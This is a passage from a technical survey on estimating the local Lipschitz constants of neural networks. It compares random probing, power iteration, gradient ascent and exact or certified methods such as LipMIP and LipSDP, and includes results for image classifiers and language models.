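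With 100 probes, the scaled estimate has a standard deviation of about 7% of the gradient norm. So the same 100 function values whose maximum is too low by a factor of 140 can also give the gradient norm at the centre to within about 14%, with 95% confidence and no access to the network's internals. The scaled estimate can be too high or too low, so unlike the maximum, it is not a lower bound.

It also makes the choice of step size more important, because each slope is typically hundreds of times smaller than the gradient norm and the scaling magnifies noise as much as signal. In the 147,456-dimensional case, independent noise of 1/384 of the gradient norm in each slope would double the sum of squares and raise the estimate by 41%.

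### Networks with many outputs

With many outputs, the gradient gives way to the Jacobian J. Its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular input directions, and σ₁ is the operator norm. A random unit vector has a squared coordinate averaging 1/d along each of those directions, so

$$\text{average of } \|Ju\|^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}{d} = \frac{\|J\|_F^2}{d}.$$

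Here ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. A typical random direction therefore gives an estimate of about ‖J‖_F/√d, which falls further below the operator norm, σ₁, when the singular values are more concentrated. The stable rank, s = ‖J‖_F²/σ₁², summarizes this concentration. It is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and n if n singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The estimate from a typical random direction is about √(s/d) times the operator norm.

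With d = 147,456, that share is 1/384 if the stable rank is 1, 1/38 if it is 100, and 1/12 if it is 1,000. A Jacobian that stretches all input directions equally has no shortfall, but the stable rank can't exceed the number of outputs, so a network with few outputs and many inputs or weights always has a large shortfall.

Jacobians with the same Frobenius norm can have very different operator norms. If one has a single non-zero singular value of 10 and another has a hundred non-zero singular values of 1, both have a Frobenius norm of 10, and random directions give both a root-mean-square slope of 10/384, but their operator norms are 10 and 1. The slopes vary more between directions for the first matrix. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026), a survey, gives variance formulas that apply here to the average of the squared slopes. Over k directions,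 the relative variance of that average is about 2/k for the first matrix and 2/(100k) for the second. Widely varying slopes therefore suggest that a few steep directions dominate. If the slopes are nearly equal, many directions contribute, but one direction several times steeper than the rest could still be among them.

When slopes vary little between random directions, taking the largest slope also raises the estimate only slightly. For the second matrix, individual slopes vary by about 7%, so the steepest of 100 random directions is less than 20% steeper than the typical one.

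Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, give a lemma that turns random probes into an upper bound on the operator norm of any matrix B, at a stated level of confidence. It uses r probes ω₁, …, ω_r whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. For any α > 1,

$$\|B\| \le \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\ \max_i \|B\omega_i\|$$

except with probability at most α⁻ʳ. The reason is short. The component of ω along B's steepest direction is a standard normal number z, so ‖Bω‖ is at least ‖B‖·|z|. The bound can fail only if |z| is below √(π/2)/α for every probe. The normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π), so each probe has at most a 1/α chance of such a small value.

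With α = 10 and ten probes, the norm is at most 8 times the largest result, except with probability one in ten billion. This 8 is not directly comparable with the earlier 180, because the probes have length about √d instead of 1. For slopes along unit directions, the factor is 8√d, or about 3,100 when d = 147,456. With 100 probes, setting α = 1.03 gives 95% confidence and a factor of 316 for unit directions, compared with 176 from the exact calculation for a single output. The lemma is looser because it has to hold for every α and every matrix.

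The estimate also overshoots if many singular values are large, because directions other than the steepest then add a lot to ‖Bω‖. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp call the estimate "somewhat crude" and say power iteration gives a better one with a similar amount of computation.

### Gradients and power iteration

For a single output, backpropagation makes random probing unnecessary. One backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes and gives the exact gradient norm. A hundred random probes take a hundred forward passes and, in the example above, typically give an estimate 1/140 as large.

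With many outputs, building the full Jacobian would take one backward pass per output. Power iteration avoids this by using only products of the Jacobian with vectors, which automatic differentiation computes quickly:

1. Draw a random unit vector v in the space of inputs or weights.
2. Compute Jv with a Jacobian-vector product, a forward pass that carries the derivative in direction v along with the values. The length of Jv is the slope in that direction.
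3. Compute Jᵀ(Jv) with a vector-Jacobian product, which is a backward pass that weights the outputs by the entries of Jv.
4. Scale the result to length 1 and use it as the new v.
5. Repeat until the slope stops rising, then start again from a few other random vectors.

Each round multiplies the component of v along the i-th singular direction by σᵢ², so the component along the steepest direction grows fastest and eventually dominates. With a single output, one round is enough, since Jᵀ(Jv) points along the gradient.

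The starting vector is almost perpendicular to the steepest direction, for the reasons above, but this matters much less than one might expect. Let c be the absolute cosine of the angle between them. After q rounds and one last Jacobian-vector product, there have been 2q + 1 multiplications. In total they stretch the vector by at least cσ₁^(2q+1), and each stretches it at least as much as the one before. The last one must therefore satisfy

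$$\|Jv_q\| \ \ge\ c^{1/(2q+1)}\,\sigma_1.$$

For d = 147,456, c exceeds 1/6,100 in 95% of draws. In those draws, ten rounds (21 products) give an estimate of at least 66% of the operator norm, and twenty rounds give at least 81%, whatever the other singular values are. Convergence is much faster if σ₁ is well above σ₂. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp describe a similar effect for low-rank approximation, where q extra rounds reduce an error factor of C to about C^(1/(2q+1)).

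The iteration still gives a lower bound on the steepest slope, and the main risk is stopping too soon. If σ₂ is only slightly smaller than σ₁, the slope can stay near σ₂ for many rounds before it rises further, but stopping there causes little error. If σ₂ is much smaller, the iteration stalls near it only when the starting direction has an exceptionally small component along the steepest direction, and a few restarts make that very unlikely.

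Kenney and Laub presented their random probes as an alternative to power iteration partly because power iteration needs the transpose of the derivative. In the matrix problems they had in mind, one could usually compute only the derivative's effect on a vector, which limited power iteration to functions with equally many inputs and outputs. Backpropagation supplies the transpose for any differentiable network, but it requires access to the network's internals. The scaled random slopes are therefore still useful for a model that one can only query, such as a language model behind a paid interface.

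All of these methods remove direction error at one point only and leave location error untouched.

### Random and worst-case perturbations in image classifiers

Trained networks behave roughly as the geometry predicts. For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction is the margin divided by the slope in that direction. If the slope in a random direction is √d times smaller than the steepest slope, random noise must be about √d times longer than the worst-case perturbation to change the label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this up to constants and extended it to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries are nearly flat. They also showed that the factor is √(d/m) for the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace, which matches the projection rule for combined slopes.

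Experiments tested the rule on two LeNet networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs, and on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19. For 1,000 images per network, they compared the shortest label-changing perturbation found in the whole input space with the shortest found in a random subspace. When the subspace has a hundredth of the dimensions, the theory predicts that its shortest perturbation will be 10 times as long. The measured ratios averaged 10.4 for both ImageNet networks and 10.5 and 11.0 for the two LeNet networks.

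For ImageNet, a hundredth of the dimensions is still about 1,500, so the experiment confirms the √(d/m) rule over a wide range but doesn't test anything close to a single random direction, where the predicted factor is about 400. Fawzi and colleagues show one picture for that case. Random noise strong enough to make VGG-F label a cauliflower an artichoke is plainly visible, while the worst-case perturbation with the same effect is far fainter. Part of their evidence for flat boundaries is also visual, in the form of two-dimensional slices through the input space. If a boundary bends strongly over the distance that random noise must travel, the factor could be quite different.

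### Language-model inputs and activations

Text does not allow arbitrarily small input steps, but one can still compare targeted and random changes. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, with random replacement at the same positions. In all six models tested, HotFlip raised the prediction loss and changed the output more than random replacement did, at both 5% and 30% of positions. Because the positions were the same, only the choice of replacement tokens can explain the difference.

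Inside the network, activations can take any value, so the comparison is closer to the theory. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, answers correctly in their original wording but incorrectly when reworded. They computed the difference between one attention layer's outputs for the original and reworded questions at the last token of the prompt, then added a change in that direction while the model processed the reworded question.

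This repaired 16 of 37 failures. Random directions of the same length repaired none in 148 attempts. Directions taken from other questions with the same correct answer letter repaired 10 of 148, so pointing towards the right letter explains only part of the effect. The useful direction also depended on the details of the prompt. Of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one of the four answer orders Hu and colleagues used.

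They used a natural direction and did not search for the steepest one, so a worst-case direction might have an even larger effect. They measured whether the answer changed rather than the slope, so the result shows that random directions are unrepresentative but not by what factor.

### Language-model weights

The contrast is most extreme in weight space, where d runs into the billions. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares random noise with an edit designed to make Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct forget particular knowledge. The edit moved the weights a distance of 443. Random noise of length 404 in the model's feed-forward layers lowered accuracy on the targeted knowledge from 0.583 to 0.562. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the noisy model scored 0.740 and the edited model scored 0.668. The comparison uses one random draw, but in so many dimensions another draw would probably give a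 similar result.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random and worst-case directions by perturbing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They measured scores for general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Along a random direction, the scores stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed, a shape they call a basin. They then used gradient-based optimisation to find the most damaging perturbation of the same length. Along its direction, every score had already collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

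A random perturbation moves the weights much less far along the steepest direction than a worst-case perturbation of the same length. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 7 billion weights has a total length of about 840, but it moves the weights only about 0.01 along any one direction fixed in advance, including the steepest. A worst-case perturbation of the same length moves them the full 840 in the steepest direction, which is farther by a factor of √d, where d is the number of weights, or about 84,000 here.

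Chen and colleagues also establish with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's score on a safety benchmark exactly unchanged at that noise level. This claim about most directions is sound, but it can't rule out steep ones, because the directions within 60° of any given direction make up less than 10<sup>−400,000,000</sup> of the sphere.

The gradient calculation applies to smooth outputs, but the benchmark scores aren't smooth. Each answer counts as right or wrong, so a model can become less confident without its score changing. Chen and colleagues report that scores based on likelihood vary smoothly where the benchmark scores are flat, so part of the flatness along random directions comes from right-or-wrong scoring. The experiment also doesn't show how steep the first drop in the worst-case curves is, because they have already collapsed by the first plotted point.

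Random noise can support a worst-case guarantee for a model's average score under that noise, though not for the original model's own score. Chen and colleagues average the score over random noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a theorem from earlier work on randomised smoothing implies that this average has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(√(2π)σ), however steep the original model is. For Qwen2.5-7B, they take σ = 0.003 and an average safety score of at least 0.9. A stronger version of the theorem then guarantees that the average stays above one half for any change to the weights shorter than about 0.0038. The noise has a length of around 250, some 65,000 times the guaranteed distance. This ratio is of order √d, where d is the number of weights, because the guarantee has to cover every direction.

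Actual training steps lie between random and worst-case directions. Chen and colleagues rescaled the weight changes from three kinds of fine-tuning to the length of their random perturbations. The safety score behaved much as it did along a random direction when the weight change came from further tuning by Qwen2.5-7B's developers on data similar to its original training data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an instruction dataset that differs more from the original data, gave a narrower and sharper basin. The safety score collapsed quickly along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples, while the general, mathematics and coding scores held up. Probing random directions would have given the same result in all three cases, because those directions don't depend on the data used for fine-tuning.

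## Why sampled points miss the steepest part of a neighbourhood

A sampled estimate can be too low even if it uses the exact steepest slope at every sampled point, because the network may be steeper somewhere between those points.

This can happen even with a very smooth function. Consider f = 3a + 2b² again, now as a function of 147,456 inputs that depends only on a and b. On the ball of radius 1, the constant is still 5, reached where b = ±1. At a random point in this ball, the size of b is typically about 1/384, for the same reason that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The slope there is √(9 + 16b²), or about 3.00002, and the steepest of 100 random points typically has a slope of 3.0001. The 100 exact gradient norms therefore agree to four digits, but all are 40% below the true constant. The chance that a random point has a slope of at least 4 is below 10<sup>−18,000</sup>.

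### A spike between the samples

A finite set of samples puts no limit on how steep the function is elsewhere. To see this, pick any point z inside the ball that isn't one of the samples, and a distance ρ smaller than the gap between z and the nearest sample. Then add a narrow cone to the network's output:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + s\,\max(0,\ \rho - \|x-z\|).$$

The cone is zero beyond distance ρ from z, so the new function has the same value and the same gradient as f at every sample. The cone has slope s within that distance, so the new function's constant is at least s − L, where L is the constant of f. Since s can be any number, the same samples are consistent with an arbitrarily large constant.

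Choosing the sample points adaptively doesn't help. If two functions give the same results at every point the procedure samples, it chooses the same points for both and produces the same estimate, even if one function is steeper elsewhere. So no finite sample gives an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant without a further assumption about the function.

Assuming that the function is a ReLU network is not enough. A ReLU network with d inputs can use 2d + 1 extra units to produce the pyramid max(0, h − s·Σ|xᵢ − zᵢ|), which has the same effect as the cone. With h = 0.001 and s = 1,000, the pyramid changes the output by at most 0.001 and extends at most 0.000001 from its centre, but its slope is at least 1,000.

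*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the same point about functions measured with noise: one cannot estimate an upper bound without sampling every point. One can construct a lower confidence bound, which stays below the true constant with a chosen probability. The paper suggests lowering the confidence level so that this bound exceeds the constant more often. But that only changes the allowance for noise, so if the outputs have no noise, the bound is the largest observed slope at any confidence level.

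### The chance of hitting a steep region

Suppose the network is steep only inside a smaller ball of radius ρ, which lies within the neighbourhood of radius r. Volume in d dimensions scales with the d-th power of the radius, so a uniformly random point lands in the steep region with probability

$$p = (\rho/r)^d.$$

A 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 3/p points when p is small.

| Number of variables d | Chance per point if ρ is half of r | Chance per point if ρ is 90% of r |
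|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 100 | 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> | 1 in 38,000 |
| 784 | 10<sup>−236</sup> | 10<sup>−36</sup> |

In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a ball with 90% of the radius fills very little of the neighbourhood. This explains the surprising last column. With 784 variables, half of all uniformly random points fall in the outermost 0.1% of the radius, so uniform sampling hardly tests the interior. Drawing the distance from the centre separately fixes that, but the directions are still random and rarely come close to any given direction.

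One could instead place the points systematically, so that every part of the neighbourhood is within δ of a sample. Comparing volumes shows that this takes at least (r/δ)ᵈ points, and a standard packing argument shows that (1 + 2r/δ)ᵈ are enough. For δ = r/10, the minimum number of points is between 10 billion and 17 trillion with ten variables, and at least 10<sup>784</sup> with 784.

### A bound on curvature turns samples into a certificate

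The spike is possible because nothing limits how fast the gradient changes. Suppose someone has proved that it changes by at most M per unit of distance anywhere in the ball. For a twice-differentiable function, M is a bound on curvature, meaning the operator norm of the matrix of second derivatives. If every point of the ball lies within δ of a sampled point xᵢ, every gradient in the ball differs from a sampled one by at most Mδ. Therefore

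$$\max_i \|\nabla f(x_i)\| \ \le\ L\ \le\ \max_i \|\nabla f(x_i)\| + M\delta,$$

and the right-hand side is a certified upper bound. The same argument works for a network with many outputs, using the operator norm of the Jacobian.

One gradient can be enough to estimate the constant if the neighbourhood is small. In the running example, M is 4 and the slope at the centre is 3, so the constant on a ball of radius 0.1 is between 3 and 3.4, however many inputs the function ignores. The true value is 3.03. On the ball of radius 1, the same gradient gives an upper bound of 7, which is no better than adding the constants of the two terms.

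Tightening that bound requires a grid. With only the two variables a and b, we can cut the square around the disc into 12 × 12 smaller squares and compute the gradient at the centre of each. Every point is within 0.118 of a centre, so Mδ is 0.47. The longest of the 144 gradients has length 4.74, so the constant is at most 4.74 + 0.47 = 5.21.

The number of points needed grows quickly with the number of variables, d. Keeping Mδ at 0.5 or less requires δ ≤ 0.125, and any covering then needs at least 8ᵈ points. With ten variables, that minimum is 1.1 billion points, and a plain square grid would use about 140 trillion. At a million gradients per second, 1.1 billion points take 18 minutes and the grid takes more than four years. With 784 variables, the minimum is 10<sup>708</sup> points.

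Parts of the ball where the slope is low can be sampled less densely. To certify that L is at most 5.5, a sample with slope 5 covers only the points within 0.5/4 = 0.125 of it, but a sample with slope 3 covers everything within 0.625. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz analysed this kind of saving for the general problem of finding and certifying the maximum of a Lipschitz function. The number of evaluations needed is nearly proportional to the integral of 1/(max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ over the region, where ε is the accuracy, so regions where f is far below its maximum contribute little. Their result applies to the slope if a curvature bound is available, since the slope is then itself Lipschitz. The number of samples still grows exponentially with d. Even if every sample had a slope of 3, certifying 5.5 would take at least 1.6ᵈ points, or 10<sup>160</sup> with 784 variables.

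M is harder to obtain. A ReLU network has no finite M, because its gradient jumps at every kink. A network with smooth activations has a finite M on a bounded region, but proving a tight bound on M for a deep network is no easier than bounding L. Estimating M from sampled second derivatives has the same problem as estimating L from sampled gradients, since the samples can miss a spike in curvature.

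### How many samples an estimate needs

Even without asking for a certificate, one can ask how many samples bring the largest observed slope close to the true constant. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, studied this for slopes between pairs of points. They first prove that a twice continuously differentiable function on a closed, bounded convex region has at least one point where the gradient's length equals the constant. They then show that among n uniformly random points, some pair has a secant slope of at least

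$$(1-\delta)L - C_0\delta \quad\text{with probability at least}\quad 1 - 3\exp\!\left(-n\kappa\,\delta^{2d-1}\right),$$

for small enough δ, where κ depends on the dimension and C₀ is some positive constant.

The exponent comes from having to get both the location and the direction right. A good pair has one point just uphill of the steepest point and the other just downhill, each inside a narrow cone around the gradient's direction. A cone of length δ and width proportional to δ² has a volume proportional to δ<sup>2d−1</sup>. With ten variables, halving δ multiplies the required number of samples by 2¹⁹, or about 500,000. (The proof assumes that both cones fit inside the region. In the running example the steepest points are on the edge of the disc, so one cone would stick out, although a pair slightly further in would probably do.)

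The theorem describes how closely a pair approaches the constant from below. It doesn't give an upper bound, because C₀ depends on the function's unknown curvature near its steepest point.

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, asked how well any method could do, including methods that choose their points adaptively. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, gives the details. Let the region be a cube with side S, and let K bound the absolute value of every second partial derivative. To estimate the Euclidean constant to within ε for every such function, a method needs at least

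$$n \ge \left(\frac{SK}{20\,\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

noise-free function values. An error below 1/200 of SK therefore takes at least 10ᵈ evaluations.

The proof uses a smooth version of the spike. If K limits the curvature, a bump whose steepest slope is 2ε can't be narrower than some multiple of ε/K. But the cube has room for exponentially many such bumps side by side. With fewer samples than positions for a bump, at least one position contains no sample. The method then gives the same answer whether or not there is a bump there, although the two Lipschitz constants differ by 2ε. Exact gradients wouldn't help, because the bump's gradient is also zero outside its small ball.

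The theorem implies that the worst-case error with n samples is at least SK/(20 n<sup>1/d</sup>). With 784 variables, a million samples lower this bound by less than 2% compared with a single sample.

Huang and colleagues also show that this rate is the best possible. Their method divides the region into cells, fits a linear function to the samples in each cell by least squares, and estimates the constant from the steepest fit. The number of noise-free samples it needs grows at the same rate, (SK/ε)ᵈ. If K is known, adding the worst-case error to the estimate gives a valid upper bound. Huang and colleagues note that without a bound on the second derivatives, no finite number of samples is guaranteed to suffice.

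These results concern the worst function in a very broad class. The local Lipschitz constant would be much easier to estimate for a network whose slope varies along only a few known directions. So the theorems show that the number of samples alone doesn't guarantee a good estimate, but not that sampled estimates of trained networks are poor.

### Where networks are steep

Several standard components of neural networks have slopes that vary greatly from place to place.

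In a ReLU network, a sampled gradient gives the exact slope of one linear piece but no information about the next. Two units can compute w·max(0, x) − w·max(0, x − ρ), which has slope w on an interval of length ρ and is flat everywhere else, and ρ can be as small as the weights allow.

**Saturated outputs.** When a two-class classifier converts its score into a probability p, the slope of p is the slope of the score times p(1 − p). That factor is 0.0001 when the classifier is 99.99% confident and 0.25 at the decision boundary. Sampling around a confidently classified input can therefore miss a slope 2,500 times as steep, even if the score is linear. Measuring the score instead of the probability avoids this problem. Gradient masking, which flattens the slopes around data points, can cause errors in the extreme-value estimator CLEVER for a similar reason.

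Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies by learned weights γ. Its slope is roughly γ divided by the standard deviation, so it is very steep where the entries are nearly equal. Software usually adds a small number to the variance, which caps the slope at about 316γ if that number is 10⁻⁵. Random vectors don't come near this cap. If a vector has 768 independent standard normal entries, their standard deviation is almost always within 10% of 1, so the slope at a sampled point is almost always close to γ.

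Self-attention layers in a language model combine information from different tokens by replacing each token's vector with a weighted average of transformed token vectors. The weights come from a softmax over scores, each of which is a product of two token vectors. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that, because the inputs multiply one another, standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs under any ℓp norm.

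A one-dimensional toy version shows how this happens. Let a query x attend to two fixed tokens, R and −R, with each score equal to the product of the query and the token. The output is R·tanh(Rx), which has slope R² at x = 0. With R = 10, the slope is 100 at x = 0 but only 0.018 at x = 0.5. The output is steepest where the two tokens get similar weight, because a small change in the query there shifts attention from one to the other.

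Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bound the constant for n tokens whose vectors have length at most R:

$$L \le \sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

Here A is the matrix that produces the scores, and V transforms the tokens before averaging. For large R the bound grows like R²√n. They also prove that when almost any fixed input is scaled up, the slope there stops growing with R and is eventually at most about ‖V‖√n. The exceptions form a set of zero volume and include ties, where two tokens share a query's highest score. In the toy version the tie is at x = 0. With random inputs, size would therefore seem hardly to matter, although inputs close to a tie can have slopes that grow with R².

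Normalisation layers limit R, so attention inside a real model has a finite constant. Castin and colleagues used power iteration to measure the steepest slope of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on text extracts of 2 to 100 tokens. The slope grew roughly as the fourth root of the length. On inputs they built from the eigenvectors of A, it grew as the square root, which is the worst-case rate. Over that range of lengths, the fourth root rises by a factor of 2.7 and the square root by a factor of 7. For the two BERT models, the constructed vectors were about as large as those from real text. For a randomly initialised GPT-2, they had to be almost four times as large. In the pretrained GPT-2, however, slopes on real text could grow even faster than the square root, apparently because longer inputs also had larger vectors.

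The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also names sequence length and input size as the two quantities that drive the bounds for attention. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) avoids the problem with a transformer whose output can't change faster than the query vector when the context is fixed. That guarantee requires a different architecture, so it doesn't cover existing language models.

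The toy attention layer has nearly flat plateaus on both sides of its steep stretch, with outputs close to −R on one and R on the other. A language model's internal activations can have the same shape if small changes don't change the attention pattern but a slightly larger one switches it. Probes that stay on one plateau give slopes near zero, however many there are. The basins that Chen and colleagues found in weight space have a similar shape.

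Depth makes steep regions harder to detect, because the slopes of successive layers multiply when their steep directions line up. In the toy layer with R = 10, the slope is at least half its maximum on about 9% of the interval from −1 to 1. If ten layers were each independently steep on 9% of inputs, all ten would be steep on about 3 inputs in 100 billion.

### Searching for the steepest point

Uniform sampling does not use earlier results to choose where to sample next. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, divide the input region into boxes and draw the next point from the box with the highest score. The score is the largest slope found there so far plus a bonus, which is larger for boxes with few samples and widely varying slopes. From time to time, the method splits the most promising box in half. On small ReLU networks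 with seven inputs and 60,000 evaluations, it found steeper points than uniform sampling, whereas a fixed division into equal boxes gave nearly the same results as uniform sampling.

With the settings in that test, the method splits a box only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, which happens 15 times in 60,000 samples. For a 784-pixel image, 15 splits would leave at least 769 of the 784 axes undivided.

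Gradient ascent on the slope scales better with dimension because it computes the direction in which the slope increases instead of finding it by trial and error. For a single output with gradient g and matrix of second derivatives H, the slope ‖g‖ increases fastest in the direction Hg. Automatic differentiation can compute Hg with a few times the computation needed for a gradient, without building H.

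1. Start from a random point in the ball and compute g.
2. Compute Hg/‖g‖ and take a small step in that direction.
3. If the new point is outside the ball, move it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat until the slope stops rising, and keep the largest slope found.
5. Start again from other points, including inputs that an adversarial attack has already perturbed.

In the 147,456-dimensional example, where a hundred random points gave a slope of 3.0001, a single ascent from a typical random point reaches 4.95 in about twenty steps, each 0.1 times the length of Hg/‖g‖. Each early step multiplies b by about 1.5, so b grows quickly even though it starts near zero. An ascent started exactly at the centre would never move, because b and Hg are both zero there.

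The method can also fail on real networks. Castin and colleagues tried gradient ascent on the slope of attention layers and got poor results, which they attribute to a highly non-convex landscape with many places to get stuck, so they constructed their steep inputs from theory instead. In a ReLU network the slope is constant within each linear piece, so Hg is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to follow. One can instead maximise the secant slope between two points of the ball, moving both. This needs only first derivatives, and because the segment between the points can cross several pieces, it can move the search from one piece to another.

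The largest slope the search finds is still only a lower bound. If many restarts reach the same maximum, that is some evidence that nothing steeper is easy to reach from random starting points. But a narrow enough spike could still lie between the points the runs evaluated.

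## Sampled estimates compared with exact and certified values

For networks with a few dozen hidden units, software can compute the exact constant. In the comparisons below, the largest sampled slope falls short of it by between almost nothing and 44%, depending on the network. For larger networks, the only reference values are certified upper bounds, some of which are too high by many orders of magnitude.

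### How the reference values are computed

LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, finds the steepest slope by solving a mixed-integer program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. This works because backpropagation through a ReLU network only multiplies by fixed weight matrices and, at each unit, either passes a value on or blocks it. The whole-number variables represent these unknown on/off states.

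1. Bound each unit's input over the whole neighbourhood. If the input can't change sign, the unit is always on or always off.
2. Give every other unit a variable a that is 0 or 1, with linear inequalities that force it to match the sign of the unit's input.
3. Encode the backward pass. Suppose the value x arriving at a unit lies between l and u, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u. The value y that leaves it must equal ax, and these inequalities enforce that:

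$$x-u(1-a)\le y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad la\le y\le ua.$$

4. Maximise the gradient's dual norm with a standard solver.

If a = 1, the first pair of inequalities gives y = x. If a = 0, the second pair gives y = 0. The solver starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program whose optimum is at least the true constant. It then fixes units as on or off and discards combinations that can't beat the best slope found so far. Stopping early still gives a valid upper bound but may save little time. Stopping once the bound was within 10% of the best slope found cut the average time by only 2% on random networks and 15% on networks trained on synthetic data.

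LipMIP handles the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. The largest networks that Jordan and Dimakis report solving have eight inputs, three hidden layers of 40 units, and 100 classes. Nazarov and colleagues ran it with a 60-second limit on untrained networks with 64 units per layer, and the largest it solved had three layers, or 192 units.

Bound propagation is far faster. It replaces each input by an interval, pushes the intervals forward to find which units could be on or off, and pushes intervals backward to bound every entry of the gradient. FastLip, a method of this kind, took 2 milliseconds on image networks for which LipMIP took 69 seconds on average. The bound is loose when many units are undetermined, because it also allows for combinations of on and off units that can't occur. In a small enough ball no unit switches, and the bound is exact. Zhang and colleagues' RecurJac tightens the backward intervals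 by computing them recursively from layer to layer, and Shi and colleagues (2022) later combined bound propagation with splitting the problem into cases.

Semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices, gives upper bounds in the Euclidean norm. The standard method is LipSDP. It relies on the fact that a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, and never in the opposite direction. Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δvⱼ be the resulting change in the input of hidden unit j, Δzⱼ the change in its output, and Δf the change in the network's output. Then Δzⱼ(Δvⱼ − Δzⱼ) is never negative. LipSDP looks for non-negative weights λⱼ and the largest F for which

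$$\|\Delta x\|^2 \;\ge\; F\,\|\Delta f\|^2+\sum_j \lambda_j\,\Delta z_j(\Delta v_j-\Delta z_j)$$

holds for every Δx and every Δz, whether or not the network can produce them. Since the sum is never negative, ‖Δf‖ is at most ‖Δx‖/√F, so 1/√F is a certified upper bound.

LipSDP combines all the layers of a network into one large matrix condition, and the computation needed to solve it grows quickly with depth. In Nazarov and colleagues' 60-second test, the largest network it handled had nine layers of 64 units, or 576 in total. Its bound also covers the whole input space, so it can be loose for a small ball. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) addresses both problems for feedforward networks. It splits the condition into a sequence of small problems, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. It also narrows the range of slopes allowed for each unit, based on the inputs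 that unit can receive within the ball. For small enough balls, its certified bound approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre.

### The shortfall on small networks

The next table compares the largest gradient norm over sampled points with the exact constant, or with an upper bound where LipMIP reached its time limit. The first five rows come from Jordan and Dimakis, who published only relative errors, averaged over many networks or balls. The other rows come from Nazarov and colleagues. The networks labeled "MNIST" distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s.

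| Hidden layers | Inputs | Neighbourhood | Samples | Sampled maximum | Exact value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 (MNIST) | 784 | ℓ∞ ball, radius 0.1 | 1,000 | – | – | 0.58 |
| 20, 20, 20 (MNIST) | 784 | ℓ1 ball, radius 0.1 | 1,000 | – | – | 0.56 |
| 20, 20, 20 (MNIST) | 784 | ℓ1 ball, radius 0.2 | 1,000 | – | – | 0.65 |
| three layers of 20 to 30 (synthetic data) | 10 | unit cube, ℓ∞ | 1,000 | – | – | 0.67 |
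| 16, 16 (random weights) | 16 | unit cube, ℓ1 | 1,000 | – | – | 0.70 |
| 8 (MNIST) | 784 | as in Jordan and Dimakis's benchmark | 5,000 | 77.080 | 77.085 | 0.9999 |
| 8, 8 (MNIST) | 784 | same | 10,000 | 79.02 | 79.25 | 0.997 |
| 20, 20 (MNIST) | 784 | same | 150,000, uniform | 277.2 | 349.7 | 0.79 |
| 20, 20 (MNIST) | 784 | same | 150,000, adaptive | 290.1 | 349.7 | 0.83 |
| 8, 8, 8 (MNIST) | 784 | same | 100,000 | 89.9 | at most 114.5 | at least 0.79 |
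| five layers of 8 (MNIST) | 784 | same | 100,000 | 94.1 | at most 429.1 | at least 0.22 |

Every sampled value here uses exact gradients, which eliminates step and direction error, so the whole shortfall is location error. Finite differences in random directions would do much worse, because in 784 dimensions a random direction captures on average only about 3% of the steepest Euclidean slope at a point.

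At a ratio of 0.58, a safe radius computed from the sampled maximum would be 72% too large. These networks have only 60 hidden units.

The almost perfect results come from the smallest networks. Eight ReLUs have at most 256 combinations of on and off, so 5,000 samples can land in most of the linear pieces that take up a noticeable share of the neighbourhood. Two layers of 20 ReLUs have up to about a trillion combinations. The estimate from 150,000 samples was still within about 20% of the exact value, but this was the best of five runs, so a single run would typically be no closer.

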